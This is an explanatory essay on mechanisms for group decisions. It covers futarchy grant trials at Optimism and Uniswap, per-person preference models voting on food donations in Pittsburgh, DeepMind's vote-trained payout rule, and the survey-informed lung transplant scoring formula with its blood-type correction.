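In *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, a council representative says something like this happened to Balancer & Beets, the project that decided the contest. The representative writes that it lost TVL when measured in ETH, and that most of the overall movement came from prices. The organisers said they would look at a version of TVL that removes the market's influence, but they haven't published figures that would settle this. Price changes don't cancel out when the two groups are compared, because when ETH rises, a project holding mostly ETH gains much more TVL than one holding mostly dollar-backed coins.

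The contest is hard to compare with the council's ordinary grants, which Optimism credited with $65.3 million in new deposits over the same dates. Optimism credited each grant with only part of its project's growth, to allow for other incentive schemes running at the time. GFX Labs, a council member, also found that the analysis measured a project called Bedrock from 20 March, although Bedrock received no OP until 29 May. The analysis counted Bedrock's whole grant as spent when only 40% had arrived.

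### Play money and self-interested forecasters

Optimism suggests that play money made the forecasts less accurate because forecasters lost nothing by overestimating. A forecaster's comment in the contest's discussion thread, *Experimenting with Futarchy for Optimism Grant Allocation Decisions*, gives some support for this. The forecaster disliked having a separate supply of tokens for each project because it gave a "sense of false abundance". With real money, a bet on one project leaves less for the others.

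But play money can work well. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) describes a contest in which a play-money market and a real-money market competed with 1,947 individuals to forecast more than 200 American football games. The play-money market finished sixth and the real-money market eighth. Servan-Schreiber has a stake in the result, since he ran the play-money market and has made a living from such markets for 25 years, but the result still makes it hard to blame play money alone.

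At Optimism, each forecaster made one set of predictions, which could influence who got the grants, and then waited three months for the answers. Football forecasters get hundreds of chances a season to learn from their mistakes, and their odds don't affect the score. The best forecaster at Optimism won 3,000 OP, while a winning project got 100,000 OP, so a candidate's own team could gain more from pushing up its project's price than from predicting accurately, as in Deep Funding's market. Participants noted that teams could easily coordinate to support their own project, although no one has shown that they did.

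Before the launch, joanbp had raised a related worry in *Futarchy experiment*, that rewarding correct predictions gives forecasters a reason to back whichever projects respond best to hype and then help make the predictions come true. An organiser replied, much as Deep Funding's organisers did, that manipulation attracts traders who profit by correcting it. This works if those traders can bet enough, but here they had a fixed allowance of play tokens, and most won nothing.

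The market was also thin enough for one person to sway. A forecaster who started with 100 tokens hesitated to sell because the sale would have changed the top five and therefore where 100,000 OP went. The forecaster held back, but someone less scrupulous could have sold.

### The council's objection

The council's main complaint was that it couldn't do its normal job. The representative who wrote about Season 8 said bluntly that "we are not traders". According to the Optimism Grants Council, three members usually review each application, and four review those that reach the final stage. They examine how the applicant would spend the money and can ask for changes. For the trial, according to the member who replied to the findings, the council had little more than names on a spreadsheet. That member left some voting slots blank.

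An organiser answered that the Foundation had given the council full control of its process and had advised it to handle these applications as usual, so any departure from that was the council's decision. The organiser added that richer applications were part of what the trial was meant to compare.

The two sides still disagree about who was responsible, but neither disputes that the council worked from less information than usual. The Optimism Grants Council's *Cycle 34 Grants Council final report* illustrates the difference. In the cycle in which the council ranked Extra Finance first for the trial, it deferred an ordinary application from Extra Finance for 150,000 OP. It approved five ordinary applications that cycle, deferred eight and declined nine, and it attributed many of the deferrals to missing answers or technical requirements.

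The council's account isn't entirely consistent. Its representative says the council had no information about how projects would use their OP, but also that Beets scored poorly because it used OP inefficiently. Perhaps members knew this from earlier grants. Either way, the trial didn't show how well the market would do against a council working normally. Forecasters also complained of having little information about spending plans, so both sides were largely judging a project's reputation and past growth. The representative suggested comparing the market with a random selection instead, which would at least show whether the forecasters did better than chance.

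### Predicting a metric and choosing one

The trial offers weak evidence that a market can pick projects whose TVL will grow. A market can't be used to decide whether TVL was the right goal. Even with perfect forecasts, Optimism would have learned only where deposits would rise, not whether they would stay or benefit the network.

Growth in TVL was Optimism's official goal for the season, so the metric had some democratic backing. But *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people may determine the values built into a futarchy decision even when a vote approves it. At Optimism, the growth team drew up the list of candidates, and the organisers wrote the question. They chose an 84-day period because the launch was late and the season ended in June. Forecasters could move the prices, but they couldn't express a preference for funding a project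 with loyal users, or one that would fail without help.

The organiser agreed with joanbp that the most likely winner might not be the most desirable one. Joanbp wanted a metric that people could try to maximise without doing harm. That is a good standard, but no one in the discussion found a metric for grants that met it. The goal also has to stay the same until the bets are settled. By January 2026, Optimism had stopped setting goals for whole seasons, partly because its strategy was changing too quickly to commit to one for six to twelve months.

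### Later rounds

The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a large crypto exchange, ran a real-money version with Butter in July 2025. Four lending services competed for $100,000 to increase their TVL on Unichain, a network in the Superchain. This time the applicants published their plans. Geer (2025), in *Case Study*, says the grant went to the project with the biggest gap between its "funded" and "not funded" forecasts. Choosing by that gap would correct the main flaw in Optimism's question. But in its launch announcement, the Foundation had said the highest forecast would win (Geer, 2025, *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*).

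Morpho won, and its TVL averaged $207 million over 30 days, 11.8% more than forecast. This looks far better than Optimism's result, but the forecast was for total TVL, not the increase. If Morpho had started at, say, $150 million, the forecast growth would have been about $35 million and the actual growth $57 million, an error of more than 60%.

Only 29 forecasters took part, trading about $70,000, and Geer reports that insiders had more influence than expected. The firm AlphaGrowth had been working to win the grant for Compound, one of the four candidates, and expected a fee for distributing the money. One of its staff also traded in the market. In AlphaGrowth's *RAC FM Chatting CFMs on Unichain wif Bryan & Kyle* (2025), he concluded that "wisdom of the crowds requires crowds" and that few people outside the industry cared which lending service had more deposits.

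Running such a market can also cost more than the grant it awards. The Uniswap Foundation (2025) committed $250,000 to Butter, although some of the work this paid for could serve later rounds. Optimism's *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings* reports that none of the season's evaluations included the cost of running the programmes. The Uniswap Foundation planned a second round in August 2025 with two grants of $400,000, but no results appear to be public.

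Futarchy has spread elsewhere. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, by the crypto investment firm Galaxy, counted 22 online organisations using decision markets to govern $50.5 million in October 2026. Good evidence on whether futarchy improves decisions is still scarce. *Futarchy in decentralized science* found that it would have led to the same decisions as the past ones examined at VitaDAO, a group that funds research, but no one traded in that simulation, and the researchers estimated the forecasts themselves, already knowing what had happened.

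Optimism doesn't appear to have held another contest, and in 2026 it moved to abolish the council. Optimism Foundation's *Council Dissolution Proposal* argued that the council's benefits didn't justify the work of running it, and that the Foundation should make a few strategic grants itself. Token holders could vote against the plan, but the Foundation said it would give a surviving council no operational support. L2BEAT's *Governance Review 100* listed the vote as closing on 15 July. L2BEAT, which votes on behalf of token holders, abstained because it didn't want to approve the loss of the community's "seat at the table" but saw no point in saving a council that couldn't function without the Foundation.

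## Models trained on people's choices: food donations in Pittsburgh and a laboratory game

Optimism's forecasters and council members had to judge each new list of candidates themselves. In a *virtual democracy*, people answer sample questions, a program fits a model to each person's answers, and the models then vote on every new case on their behalf. An early version from 2018 dealt with self-driving cars. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that it merged the choices of 1.3 million people into one summary model because there is no time in a driving emergency to consult a separate model for each person. Surveys that set priorities for donated organs rest on a similar idea, as do recent trials in which language models vote on city budgets in place of residents.

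Kahng and colleagues were part of a team that tried virtual democracy on a slower decision, where to send surplus food. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, takes calls from shops and caterers with food about to expire, picks a charity that can use it, and posts the trip on an app for volunteer drivers. On a busy day, each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports that dispatchers often chose whichever charity was convenient, and that a fifth of the charities received 70% of the donations. The organisation wanted to spread the food more evenly and reduce dispatchers' workload, but its staff weren't sure how to balance need against distance. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so the nearest charity often isn't the neediest, and long drives make volunteers harder to recruit.

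### A model for each person

The researchers worked with 23 participants over a year: three staff members, eight people from recipient charities, six donors and six volunteers (counting a couple who answered together as one). Fifteen completed every session. The participants had all either responded to an email or worked for the organisation, and all but one were white. Nobody who ate the food took part. The organisation had no contact details for those people, so the researchers relied on the charities' staff to represent them.

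A website showed people two randomly generated charities and asked which should get a donation. For each charity, it listed the travel time, the number of people served, how recently and how often the charity had received food, and the poverty rate, income and access to fresh food in the area. The researchers had chosen these factors from earlier interviews. They left out addresses and types of charity, which might have led people to guess at the clients' race, gender or age.

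Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions in the first session. The program then looked for weights that would explain the answers. If *x* and *y* are the lists of facts about two charities, and β is a person's list of weights, the model gives the probability of choosing *x* as

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ(β · (*x* − *y*))

after suitable scaling, where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A charity's score is therefore a weighted sum of its facts, and the closer two scores are, the less certain the prediction. The researchers also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the weighted sum was the most accurate, much as simple models did well in Deep Funding's first contest.

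In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. Many then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their first model. The researchers tested the trained models and the handwritten rules on 50 new pairs, and *WeBuildAI* gives the results for 14 people. The trained models matched each person's answers 83% of the time on average, ranging from 56% to 94%. The handwritten rules averaged 78%.

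Of the 15 people who had both a model fitted to their answers and one built from their own rules, ten chose the fitted model to represent them. One of the others, who ran a shelter and food pantry, kept his own rules even though they matched only 76% of his answers, while the fitted model matched 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his case-by-case choices.

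### How the models vote

When a donation arrives, each model ranks all the charities that could take it, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With *m* charities, a model gives *m* − 1 points to its first choice, *m* − 2 to its second, and so on down to zero. Suppose there are three models and three charities, and every model correctly predicts its owner's ranking:

| Model | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
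|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | C | B |

A has 4 points, B has 3 and C has 2, so A gets the food. If model 1 mistakenly ranks B above A, A drops to 3 points, B rises to 4, and the food goes to B. If model 2 mistakenly ranks A above C instead, A wins by even more. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking always changes the gap between them by two points, and A led B by only one. In a list of 380 charities, where each model can give a charity up to 379 points, a single swap of neighbours would rarely change the winner.

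Participants also helped decide how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46% of the vote to the staff, 24% to the recipient charities, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The donors agreed that they should have the least say, since their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. Because there were only three staff, each staff member's model had about 15% of the total vote, more than eight times as much as a donor's.

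The dispatcher made the final choice from a screen showing the 12 charities with the most points, the average position each group's models had given them, and any factor on which a charity stood out, such as a very high poverty rate. One staff member liked this arrangement because a computer would never have details such as that people at a certain charity love peaches and bake pies with them. Seven participants wanted the screen to show each group's first choice as well, because often none of these was among the 12. The Borda count tends to favour charities that most models rank fairly high over charities that a few models rank first.

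### When the predictions are wrong

Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules would usually give the same result with predicted rankings as with people's real ones. They assumed that each person has a true ranking and that the model's errors follow a *Mallows distribution*, in which the probability of predicting a particular ranking is proportional to φ^*d*, where *d* is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order and φ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how noisy the predictions are. The model would put a person's first and second choices in the wrong order with probability φ/(1 + φ), or 20% if φ is 0.25.

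Their theorem concerns two candidates, *x* and *x′*, where *x* has the higher Borda score in the true rankings. Let β now stand for the models' accuracy when they compare a person's first choice with the candidate in place κ. (The larger κ is, the easier the comparison, so high accuracy is less impressive.) The theorem requires β to be above one half. Then, for any ε above zero, there is a constant *T*, which depends only on β and ε, such that if the average scores of *x* and *x′* differ by at least 2*s*, with *s* ≥ *T*κ log κ, then

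P(the predicted rankings also put *x* ahead of *x′*) ≥ 1 − ε^*n*

where *n* is the number of voters. For a clear enough gap, the chance of a mistake therefore shrinks exponentially as the group grows. The proof works because one model is unlikely to misplace a candidate by many positions, and to close a wide gap, the errors of all the models together would have to add up to a very large displacement.

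The theorem guarantees less for small groups. With φ at 0.95 and 23 models, the inequality in the proof gives a guarantee only if the gap is at least about 390 places, which is impossible with 380 charities. Results were better in simulations with 100 voters and 40 candidates. When the voters' true rankings were broadly similar, the Borda count never put two candidates in the wrong order if φ was 0.3 or less, even though a model at 0.3 reverses a person's top two choices 23% of the time. Noisier predictions led to mistakes, mostly between candidates with similar scores.

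Rules that follow the majority on each pair can be much more fragile. Suppose there are ten candidates, and 60% of people rank X first and A second, while the other 40% rank A first and X last. X beats A by 60 to 40. If the models swap candidates that are next to each other in a person's ranking 20% of the time, a fifth of X's supporters appear to prefer A, and X's share falls to 48%. The models of the other group hardly ever make the reverse mistake, because A and X are so far apart in their rankings, so the errors don't cancel out and adding voters doesn't help. The Borda count puts A first with or without the errors. This is more stable, but the candidate that 60% of people like best loses, and the theorem doesn't establish that this is the better result.

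The proof also assumes that each model's errors are independent of the others'. In Pittsburgh, every fitted model used the same few factors. If a charity had no refrigerator and none of the factors captured this, all 23 models would overrate it. Participants also chose unequal weights for the votes, so the 23 models average out independent errors only about as well as 12 equally weighted ones would.

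### Compared with the dispatchers

The researchers ran the finished system on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had placed over five months in 2018:

| | Dispatchers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per charity | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one charity | 59 | 20 |
| Share received by the half of charities with the fewest donations | About 5% | About 20% |
| Gini index (0 means perfectly equal) | 68 | 42 |
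| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the models spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, without longer drives. The simulation checked that a charity was open and accepted that type of food, but it didn't allow charities to turn down donations or dispatchers to reject recommendations. The researchers had connected the tool to the organisation's database, and *WeBuildAI* describes a trial in daily operation as the next step.

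The comparison also can't show how much the participants' judgments contributed. Choosing charities at random produced an even lower Gini index of 32. The researchers didn't test a simple rule, such as sending food to the nearest charity that hasn't had any for a month, which might have achieved much of the same improvement without 23 people and a year of interviews. They could also have changed some participants' answers and counted how many donations went to different charities as a result.

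Taking part changed people's opinions. One volunteer had doubted that an algorithm could help with such complicated decisions, but came to trust it "wholeheartedly". Eight participants came to think better of 412 Food Rescue, some because they had learned how hard the choices were. Staff discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour medium-sized or large charities. They had also assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely. One staff member wondered whether the organisation had been hearing only from people who complained.

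Another volunteer lost some trust when she saw that the staff's models gave much less weight to poverty and access to food, which she had weighted heavily. She thought the algorithm was fair because everyone had helped to make it, but she couldn't tell whether the others had thought as carefully about their answers as she had.

### A rule trained on votes

The Pittsburgh models predicted which charity a person would choose. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind instead trained a system to design a rule that people would vote for after experiencing its results. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tested this approach in an online game played for real money (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022).

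Four players each receive some coins in every round and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. One player always gets 10 coins, while the other three each get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the version of the game. The researchers compared the AI's rule with three others. The table shows what each of those would pay if the rich player put in 5 of 10 coins and the others put in both of their 2 coins, which makes a fund of 17.6. The last column gives the AI rule's share of the vote against each, over all versions of the game:

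| Rival rule | Rich player receives | Each other player receives | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

Each rival has a weakness. Equal shares reward people who contribute nothing. Paying players according to how many coins they contribute preserves the original inequality. Paying them according to the fraction of their coins they contribute compensates for that inequality, but in this example the rich player puts in 5 coins and gets back 2.5, so has good reason to stop contributing.

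To train the AI, the researchers first recorded people playing, then built neural networks that imitated how those people played and voted. Training with live players would have been too slow and expensive, so the AI tried out rules on these simulated players and adjusted its rule to win more of their votes. New groups of people then compared the AI's rule with a rival rule, and the researchers used the new data to improve the simulated players and train the AI again.

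The resulting rule paid people mainly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Its lead over the strongest rival was small, and in the most unequal version of the game it got 47.4% of the vote, which was not reliably different from a tie.

When the researchers trained a second AI on simulated players who maximised their own winnings, instead of ones who imitated real people, it learned to favour the three poorer players, who had most of the votes. The rich player then stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Of the real players, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. When all four players started with the same number of coins, the two rules did about equally well.

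In an experiment described in Koster and colleagues' preprint, 61 former players also tried to design a better rule. They practised dividing the fund for about an hour, and earned £2 for each vote they won. The AI's rule got 63.3% of the votes against them. They had far less practice than the AI, though, and they tended to reward poorer players too little for giving generously.

Players' votes determined what the AI tried to achieve, but the researchers chose the game, the rival rules and the principle that the majority should win. They presented the work as a way to develop policies, with elected people still deciding whether to adopt them. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, describes a later method that removes one of those choices. The method starts with a random rule, has people vote between two runs of it, trains a new rule on their votes, and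 repeats. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people, but the review describes most of the field as being at the proof-of-concept stage.

### Different answers on different days

All these methods assume that a person's answers reveal a reasonably settled view. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, they asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. They repeated some pairs, changing the order of the patients and their details. The larger of their two studies analysed responses from 52 people.

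People departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time on easy pairs, but 12% to 14% of the time on three controversial pairs. At that higher rate, two answers from the same person about the same pair would differ roughly one time in five. Only five people were perfectly consistent. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests that carelessness wasn't the cause. They changed their minds most often when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims.

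Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person chose the same patient in about 80% to 83% of all possible pairs, depending on the type of model. Much of the disagreement came from having only about 60 answers per session. Even models fitted to answers generated from a perfectly consistent rule agreed only 89% of the time. Anyone who wants a model to vote on their behalf would therefore benefit a good deal from answering more questions, spread over several days.

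Some inconsistency is also fairly harmless. If a person finds two charities almost equally deserving, a model that picks the "wrong" one matters little to that person, and random errors in different models partly cancel out. But not all inconsistency is random. One of the Pittsburgh staff gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote general rules, and more to travel time when she compared particular charities. She eventually chose the model based on comparisons because she thought it more practical. Averaging her answers wouldn't have settled which view was hers, and a designer who had offered only one way of answering would have decided that for her.

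### Losing every vote

A person on the losing side of an election can hope to win the next one, but models that don't change will keep splitting the same way. Suppose three models rank a nearby charity first, a moderately distant one second and a poor, distant one last, while two models rank them in the opposite order. The Borda scores are 6, 5 and 4, so the nearby charity wins every time.

In Pittsburgh, the models factored in how recently a charity had received food, so a charity that had just received a donation would usually drop in the rankings. This lets charities take turns, but the majority's view of what matters still determines which charities receive food most often. The staff held 46% of the vote, which made their view especially hard to outvote.

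Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest building protection for minorities into the AI's objective. The rich player in their game already had some protection, because they could contribute less if a rule took too much, leaving the others with less to share. People who depend on food donations have nothing comparable to withhold. Another possible protection is a lottery, which the game used in its final vote. A rule chosen by three of the four players had a 75% chance of being used, and the fourth player's choice had a 25% chance. A food charity could allocate some donations this way so that a minority's first choice would sometimes win, though the charity would then have to explain to the other charities why chance had decided.

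### Models that can't change their minds

Several people in Pittsburgh learned something from seeing the others' models. A committee member who learns something in a meeting can vote differently right away, but a fitted model keeps its old weights until its owner answers more questions or edits the rules. The researchers planned to let people update their models at any time, which would help only if people noticed that their views had changed and took the trouble to update. The votes of a model that nobody has updated for three years look as certain as those of a new one.

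A dispatcher can correct some of these mistakes, but only when something looks wrong. The models also can't take account of reasons their factors don't cover, or persuade one another. Tacchetti and colleagues similarly criticize training AI on votes because it leaves out discussion, institutions and representatives. They hope language models will help people reach agreement by talking as well as by voting.

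If people can update their models freely, they can also do so strategically. Lee and colleagues thought this unlikely to be a problem, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations and nobody can foresee what a false answer will gain. This is convincing for a single donation, but a charity's size and the poverty rate in its area stay much the same from one donation to the next, so a manager who always favoured charities like their own would gain a small advantage each time. Tacchetti and colleagues warn more generally that people who know their behaviour will train a system may try to influence the result, and that the training is not guaranteed to withstand this.

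## Organ allocation: public surveys, an optimisation tool and a deciding committee

In Pittsburgh, a separate model voted for each participant on every donation. The United States uses a single formula to rank patients who need a lung transplant. To choose the formula's weights, a committee surveyed patients, professionals and the public, and used software that predicts the consequences of different weights.

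### From categories to points

A 1984 law set up the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees. Volunteer committees of clinicians and patients draft the policy for each organ. The public then comments on the draft, and OPTN's Board votes on it. Under federal rules, a policy must put urgent patients first, avoid futile transplants and promote access. It can consider where patients live only as far as those and similar aims require.

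The old lung policy sorted patients into 36 categories, as Miller and Alcorn (2021) explain in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, a briefing for the Board. Patients within 250 nautical miles (463 km) who had the donor's blood type came before those with a different but compatible one. A very sick patient with a compatible type 251 nautical miles away therefore couldn't rank above a healthier patient with the donor's type 249 nautical miles away.

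*Continuous distribution* replaces the categories with a score out of 100. It has applied to lungs since 9 March 2023. Each factor's weight is the most points a patient can get for it, and a *rating scale* determines how many of those points the patient actually gets. The Board changed the weights in an emergency decision that took effect on 7 May 2026, which OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out:

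| Factor | Weight from 2023 | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over the next year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Outcome (expected survival over five years with one) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type that makes a match harder | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that make a match harder | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that makes a match harder | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 when joining the list | 20 | 18.89 |
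| Past living organ donor | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor) | 10 | 15 |

For patients aged 12 or over, if *d* is the number of days a patient can expect to live during the next year without a transplant, and *s* is the number during the five years after one, the current formulas are

urgency points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24

outcome points = 23.61 × *s* / 1,826

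Losing a day adds more urgency points for a patient with a month to live than for one with ten months. Outcome points rise by the same amount for every extra day.

Suppose a donor with blood type O has lungs that would suit two adults, Ruth and Tom. Ruth has type O blood and is at a hospital 800 nautical miles away. She is expected to live 146 days without a transplant and 1,400 with one. Tom has type A blood and is 50 miles away. He is expected to live 219 days without a transplant and 1,450 with one. Neither has donated an organ, and neither gets points for height or antibodies.

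| | Ruth, current rules | Tom, current rules | Ruth, rules before May 2026 | Tom, rules before May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 5.8 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Outcome | 18.1 | 18.7 | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| Blood type | 4.7 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Distance | 6.8 | 14.7 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| **Total** | **35.4** | **36.3** | **38.0** | **32.7** |

Tom now gets the first offer, but Ruth would have had it before May. Doctors who think the formula scores a patient too low can ask a review board for extra points, except for distance.

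### What the survey asked

In 2020 OPTN invited anyone with an interest in lung transplants to compare six goals in pairs. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports that 196 people took part. Of these, 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or their relatives, an unusually high share for an OPTN consultation. People who finished in one sitting took eight minutes on average, or about 30 seconds for each of the 16 comparisons. Given how often people change their answers about who should get a kidney, some would probably have answered differently on another day.

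The method was the *analytic hierarchy process*, which turns pairwise answers into weights. Respondents say which goal matters more and rate the difference from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). Suppose someone rates urgency 2 times as important as outcome and 5 times as important as distance, and outcome 3 times as important as distance. A standard way to get the weights is to multiply the numbers in each row, take the cube root (because there are three goals), and divide by the sum of the roots:

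| | Urgency | Outcome | Distance | Product | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2.15 | 58.2% |
| Outcome | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.14 | 30.9% |
| Distance | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.067 | 0.41 | 10.9% |

The answers are slightly inconsistent, since 2 × 3 is 6, not 5. When every pair has one answer, the method handles the inconsistency as Deep Funding's original formula did and gives the same weights.

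Suppose a second person gives the same answers with urgency and outcome swapped. Averaging the two people's ratios (with a geometric mean, so that "twice" and "half" cancel out) gives urgency and outcome 44.3% each, although neither person thinks they matter equally. Similarly, patients and hospital staff in the survey gave extreme answers in both directions when comparing urgency with outcome, but the averages leaned only moderately either way.

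The groups also differed. Hospital staff were the only group to rank urgency first. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, ranked past living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Considering only urgency and outcome, the general public gave outcome 64% of the combined weight, compared with 44% from hospital staff and a third in the old formula.

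### Where the committee departed from the survey

The committee's members did the exercise too. The table compares their answers with the survey's, counting its six groups equally, and with estimates of the weights implicit in the old policy. All figures are percentages:

| | Old policy | Survey | Committee members | 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 18 | 27 | 25 |
| Outcome | 3 | 19 | 10 | 25 |
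| Hard-to-match biology | 5 | 18 | 19 | 15 |
| Children | 4 | 22 | 26 | 20 |
| Past living donors | – | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Placement efficiency | 81 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

(Alcorn's table gives 10% for the committee's view of biology, but its weights then add up to only 91%. The report's separate total for fairness goals implies 19%.)

The biggest change from the committee's own answers was in the weight given to outcome, which rose from 10% to 25%. The survey results supported an increase, and simulations suggested that splitting 50% equally between urgency and outcome would save the most lives overall. The survey had asked about survival for one year after a transplant, which several people said in written comments was too short. The committee switched to five years after checking that the predictions would be about as reliable.

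The committee gave past living donors less than half the weight derived from the survey, arguing that they very rarely need lungs and that a higher weight would leave fewer points for other factors. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the committee could have reduced all the other weights by the same proportion. That would have kept patients who had never donated in the same order and changed only how many of them a past donor overtook.

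Some of the figures Miller and Alcorn gave the Board don't match the survey report. They described biology as respondents' most important factor, at about 40%, but in the report it came fourth, at 18%. They also wrote that the community wanted urgency and outcome to count for about a quarter each, which differs from the report too. Counting every respondent equally, which gives hospital staff more influence, might explain part of this second difference. A Board member who read only the briefing would have had an inaccurate picture of what people wanted.

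It is also unclear what a 10% weight for distance means to someone answering a survey. The 81% estimate for the old policy compares a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, and Alcorn notes that the figure would be far lower over realistic distances. A weight therefore has a definite meaning only with a rating scale, and the survey didn't ask people to choose the scales.

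### What the MIT tool predicts

The models in Deep Funding and Pittsburgh predict people's judgments. The tool for lungs, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built with the network's then operator, predicts what would happen to patients under different weights. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, describe how it works:

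1. The researchers choose many sets of weights at random and run each through a simulator, which replays the allocation of lungs to patients from 2009 to 2011.
2. They fit a simple formula to each outcome. Predicted deaths, for example, could be β₁*w*₁ + … + β₆*w*₆ + γ, where the *w*'s are the weights of six factors and the program learns the other numbers from the simulations.
3. A user picks something to minimise, such as deaths, and sets limits on other outcomes. The program finds the best weights in seconds, because it no longer has to run the slow simulator each time.
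4. Repeating this with a stricter or looser limit produces a curve that shows how much of one aim the user must give up to get more of another.

In one example, the user asked the tool to minimise deaths while keeping the median distance to at most 200 nautical miles and not lowering the transplant rate for children under 12. The tool found weights that cut predicted deaths from 1,077 to 932. Previously, committees had picked weights, waited for a simulation, and tried again if they disliked the result.

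The tool's curves helped the committee to narrow down the options for a final set of simulations. These are the results with urgency and outcome weighted equally:

| Weight on placement efficiency | Predicted deaths on the waiting list | Median distance (nautical miles) | Lungs likely to go by air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 435 | 195 | 81% |
| 10% | 260 | 353 | 79% |
| 15% | 269 | 283 | 73% |
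| 20% | 280 | 236 | 69% |

Papalexopoulos and colleagues call 10% an "inflection point", because lower weights added distance without saving many more lives. The committee chose 10%, which also matched the survey. But deciding whether saving 20 more people on the waiting list is worth moving the median lung another 117 miles requires a value judgment as well as these figures. Weighing urgency against outcome was also a value judgment, because giving urgency twice the weight of outcome would have reduced predicted deaths on the list further, to 231, but slightly more recipients would have died within two years of a transplant.

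Before any calculation, the researchers required in their worked example that differences in transplant rates by age, sex, height and blood group be no larger than under the old policy. This keeps a new policy from widening those differences, but treats the existing ones as acceptable. The simulator lacked data on antibodies and past living donors, so the committee had to set the weights for those factors without it.

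### The first results and the blood type error

OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* reports that lung transplants rose by 15.9% in the new policy's first three months compared with the previous three. The number of patients who left the waiting list because they had died or become too sick fell from 52 to 30. A drop that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if the underlying rate hadn't changed, but comparing two short periods can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the supply of donors. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of later research, also reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the list.

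The simulations were accurate on these overall measures. They predicted a 40% fall in deaths, and removals for death or sickness fell by 42%. They predicted a median distance of 353 nautical miles, and the actual figure was 344. But they wrongly predicted a higher transplant rate for type O patients, who make up about half the list. The number of type O patients who received lungs fell from 308 to 276.

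Type O patients can safely take lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to anyone. The old categories generally offered lungs first to patients with the donor's blood type, which protected type O patients. Continuous distribution replaced this protection with points, and the share of type O lungs going to type O patients dropped from 86.3% to 67.5%. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) explains that the simulator had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. Many of the extra transplants it predicted for type O patients would have been medically impossible.

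The rating scale made matters worse because, although blood type had a weight of 5, only patients who could accept almost no donors would score high on it. Type O patients, who are incompatible with half of donors, got only 0.455 points, about 0.4 more than type A patients. A committee member reading the list of weights would have had no reason to suspect that the 5 points were almost impossible to get.

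The MIT tool didn't reveal the problem. According to its charts, a blood type weight above 10% could leave patients with types A and AB worse off than the others, and the committee used the charts to justify a low weight. When the MIT team later tested corrections, it had to adjust its version of the simulator for the same fault, which suggests that the original charts were wrong too. Before the launch, MIT Sloan quoted Nikolaos Trichakis, one of the researchers, as saying that the system was "projected to be more equitable across different blood groups".

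OPTN found the problem because the committee had decided in advance to monitor transplants by blood type. The committee saw the figures in July 2023, held a two-week public consultation in August and September, and had a correction in force by 27 September. The correction kept the weight at 5 but changed the scale, so that type O patients got all 5 points, type B 2.24 and type A 0.30.

Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared adult patients in the six and a half months before and after the correction. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they found that the transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29%. This took it from 40% to 52% of the rate for type A patients before the correction, so a large gap remained.

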